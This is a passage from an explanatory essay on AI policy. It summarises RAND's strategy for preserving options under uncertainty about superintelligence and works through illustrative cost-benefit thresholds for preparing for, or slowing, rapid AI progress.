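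The criticism gives a government good reason to discount a company's forecast, and even better reason to examine the policy the company proposes with it. It would be odd for a company to request, purely for profit, an outside body with the power to block its own releases. A request for subsidies or exemption from lawsuits should arouse more suspicion. Amodei's November essay opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm, which counts in its favour, but it also supports chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

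### Keeping the options open

In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the US that does not rely on any one forecast of how AI will develop. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the strategy aims to preserve the country's ability to secure an advantage over its rivals, and humanity's ability to survive with some control over its future.

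RAND compares seven other strategies. The US could dominate AI and suppress its rivals, build superintelligence jointly with China, or coordinate informally while preparing for accidents. It could seek a worldwide halt, or stop its own most advanced work and destroy foreign programmes if necessary. If everything else had failed, it could build remote, self-sufficient settlements where some people might survive. Or it could accelerate and trust markets to produce safety along the way. The best choice depends on five things that nobody yet knows:

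| Uncertainty | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon be too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | The case for speed is stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and deploying it becomes more attractive | Restrain it, or find other ways to protect civilisation |
| Can countries cooperate to hold AI back? | Agreements become possible | Only coercion could hold it back |
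| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may be sensible, if the US could keep the lead | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
| Can technology controls stop AI programmes at home and abroad? | Threats to stop them may work | Others can continue whatever the US does |

Until the answers are clearer, RAND recommends that the US invest in what most of the strategies need, including safety research, ways of tracking computing power and verifying agreements, security agencies that understand AI, and emergency plans. An earlier RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), argues that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control alongside it and relations between rival powers stay stable enough to make that possible.

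Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the summary. He thinks the US is mostly following the acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts or brakes. If he is right, the government hasn't adopted the Manhattan Project idea either, since acceleration relies on markets rather than a state programme.

The main attraction of RAND's approach is that it doesn't depend on superintelligence being certain, or even likely. But a government can't keep every option open. Preparing to destroy foreign data centres would make it harder to persuade China to build superintelligence jointly. Waiting for better evidence would also eventually rule out some options, such as an agreement to share power, which both sides must sign before either knows who will win.

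### The cost of preparing for nothing

Suppose the US spent $50 billion a year for ten years on monitoring, safety research and emergency plans. If no singularity came, it would have wasted up to $500 billion. If one came and the country wasn't ready, suppose the damage would be $30 trillion, about a year of American output, and that preparation would have prevented a fifth of it. Preparing is then worth the money if the chance of a singularity is above

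$500 billion / (0.2 × $30 trillion) = 8.3%.

Much of the spending would be useful even in a world of normal AI, because it would make software more secure and responses to epidemics faster. If these benefits alone were worth $300 billion, the threshold would fall to 3.3%.

Slowing AI down costs more. Suppose AI would otherwise add one percentage point a year to economic growth. Delaying it by a year would leave American output about 1% lower in each following year, a loss of roughly $300 billion a year, or $3 trillion over ten years. If the delay also prevented a fifth of the damage from a singularity, it would pay for itself only if the chance of one were above 50%.

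These figures are invented, and they leave out extinction. If the possible loss were a thousand times larger, both thresholds would fall almost to zero, and a government could use the same reasoning to justify nearly anything. The decision would then depend on whether a measure worked and whether it could make things worse. A crash programme to build superintelligence first does badly on that test. It wastes money and antagonises rivals if no singularity comes, and the hurry may make a singularity go wrong if one does.

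Some of these measures are also easier to reverse than others. A government can close a monitoring office or cancel an emergency plan, and a company can resume training after a six-week pause, but neither can stop a rival's programme that began in response to its own. A government that prepares early can also wait for stronger evidence before taking the more expensive step of slowing AI development. A government that cannot measure how fast AI is improving may have to impose a long delay on little evidence, or may learn too late that a delay was needed.
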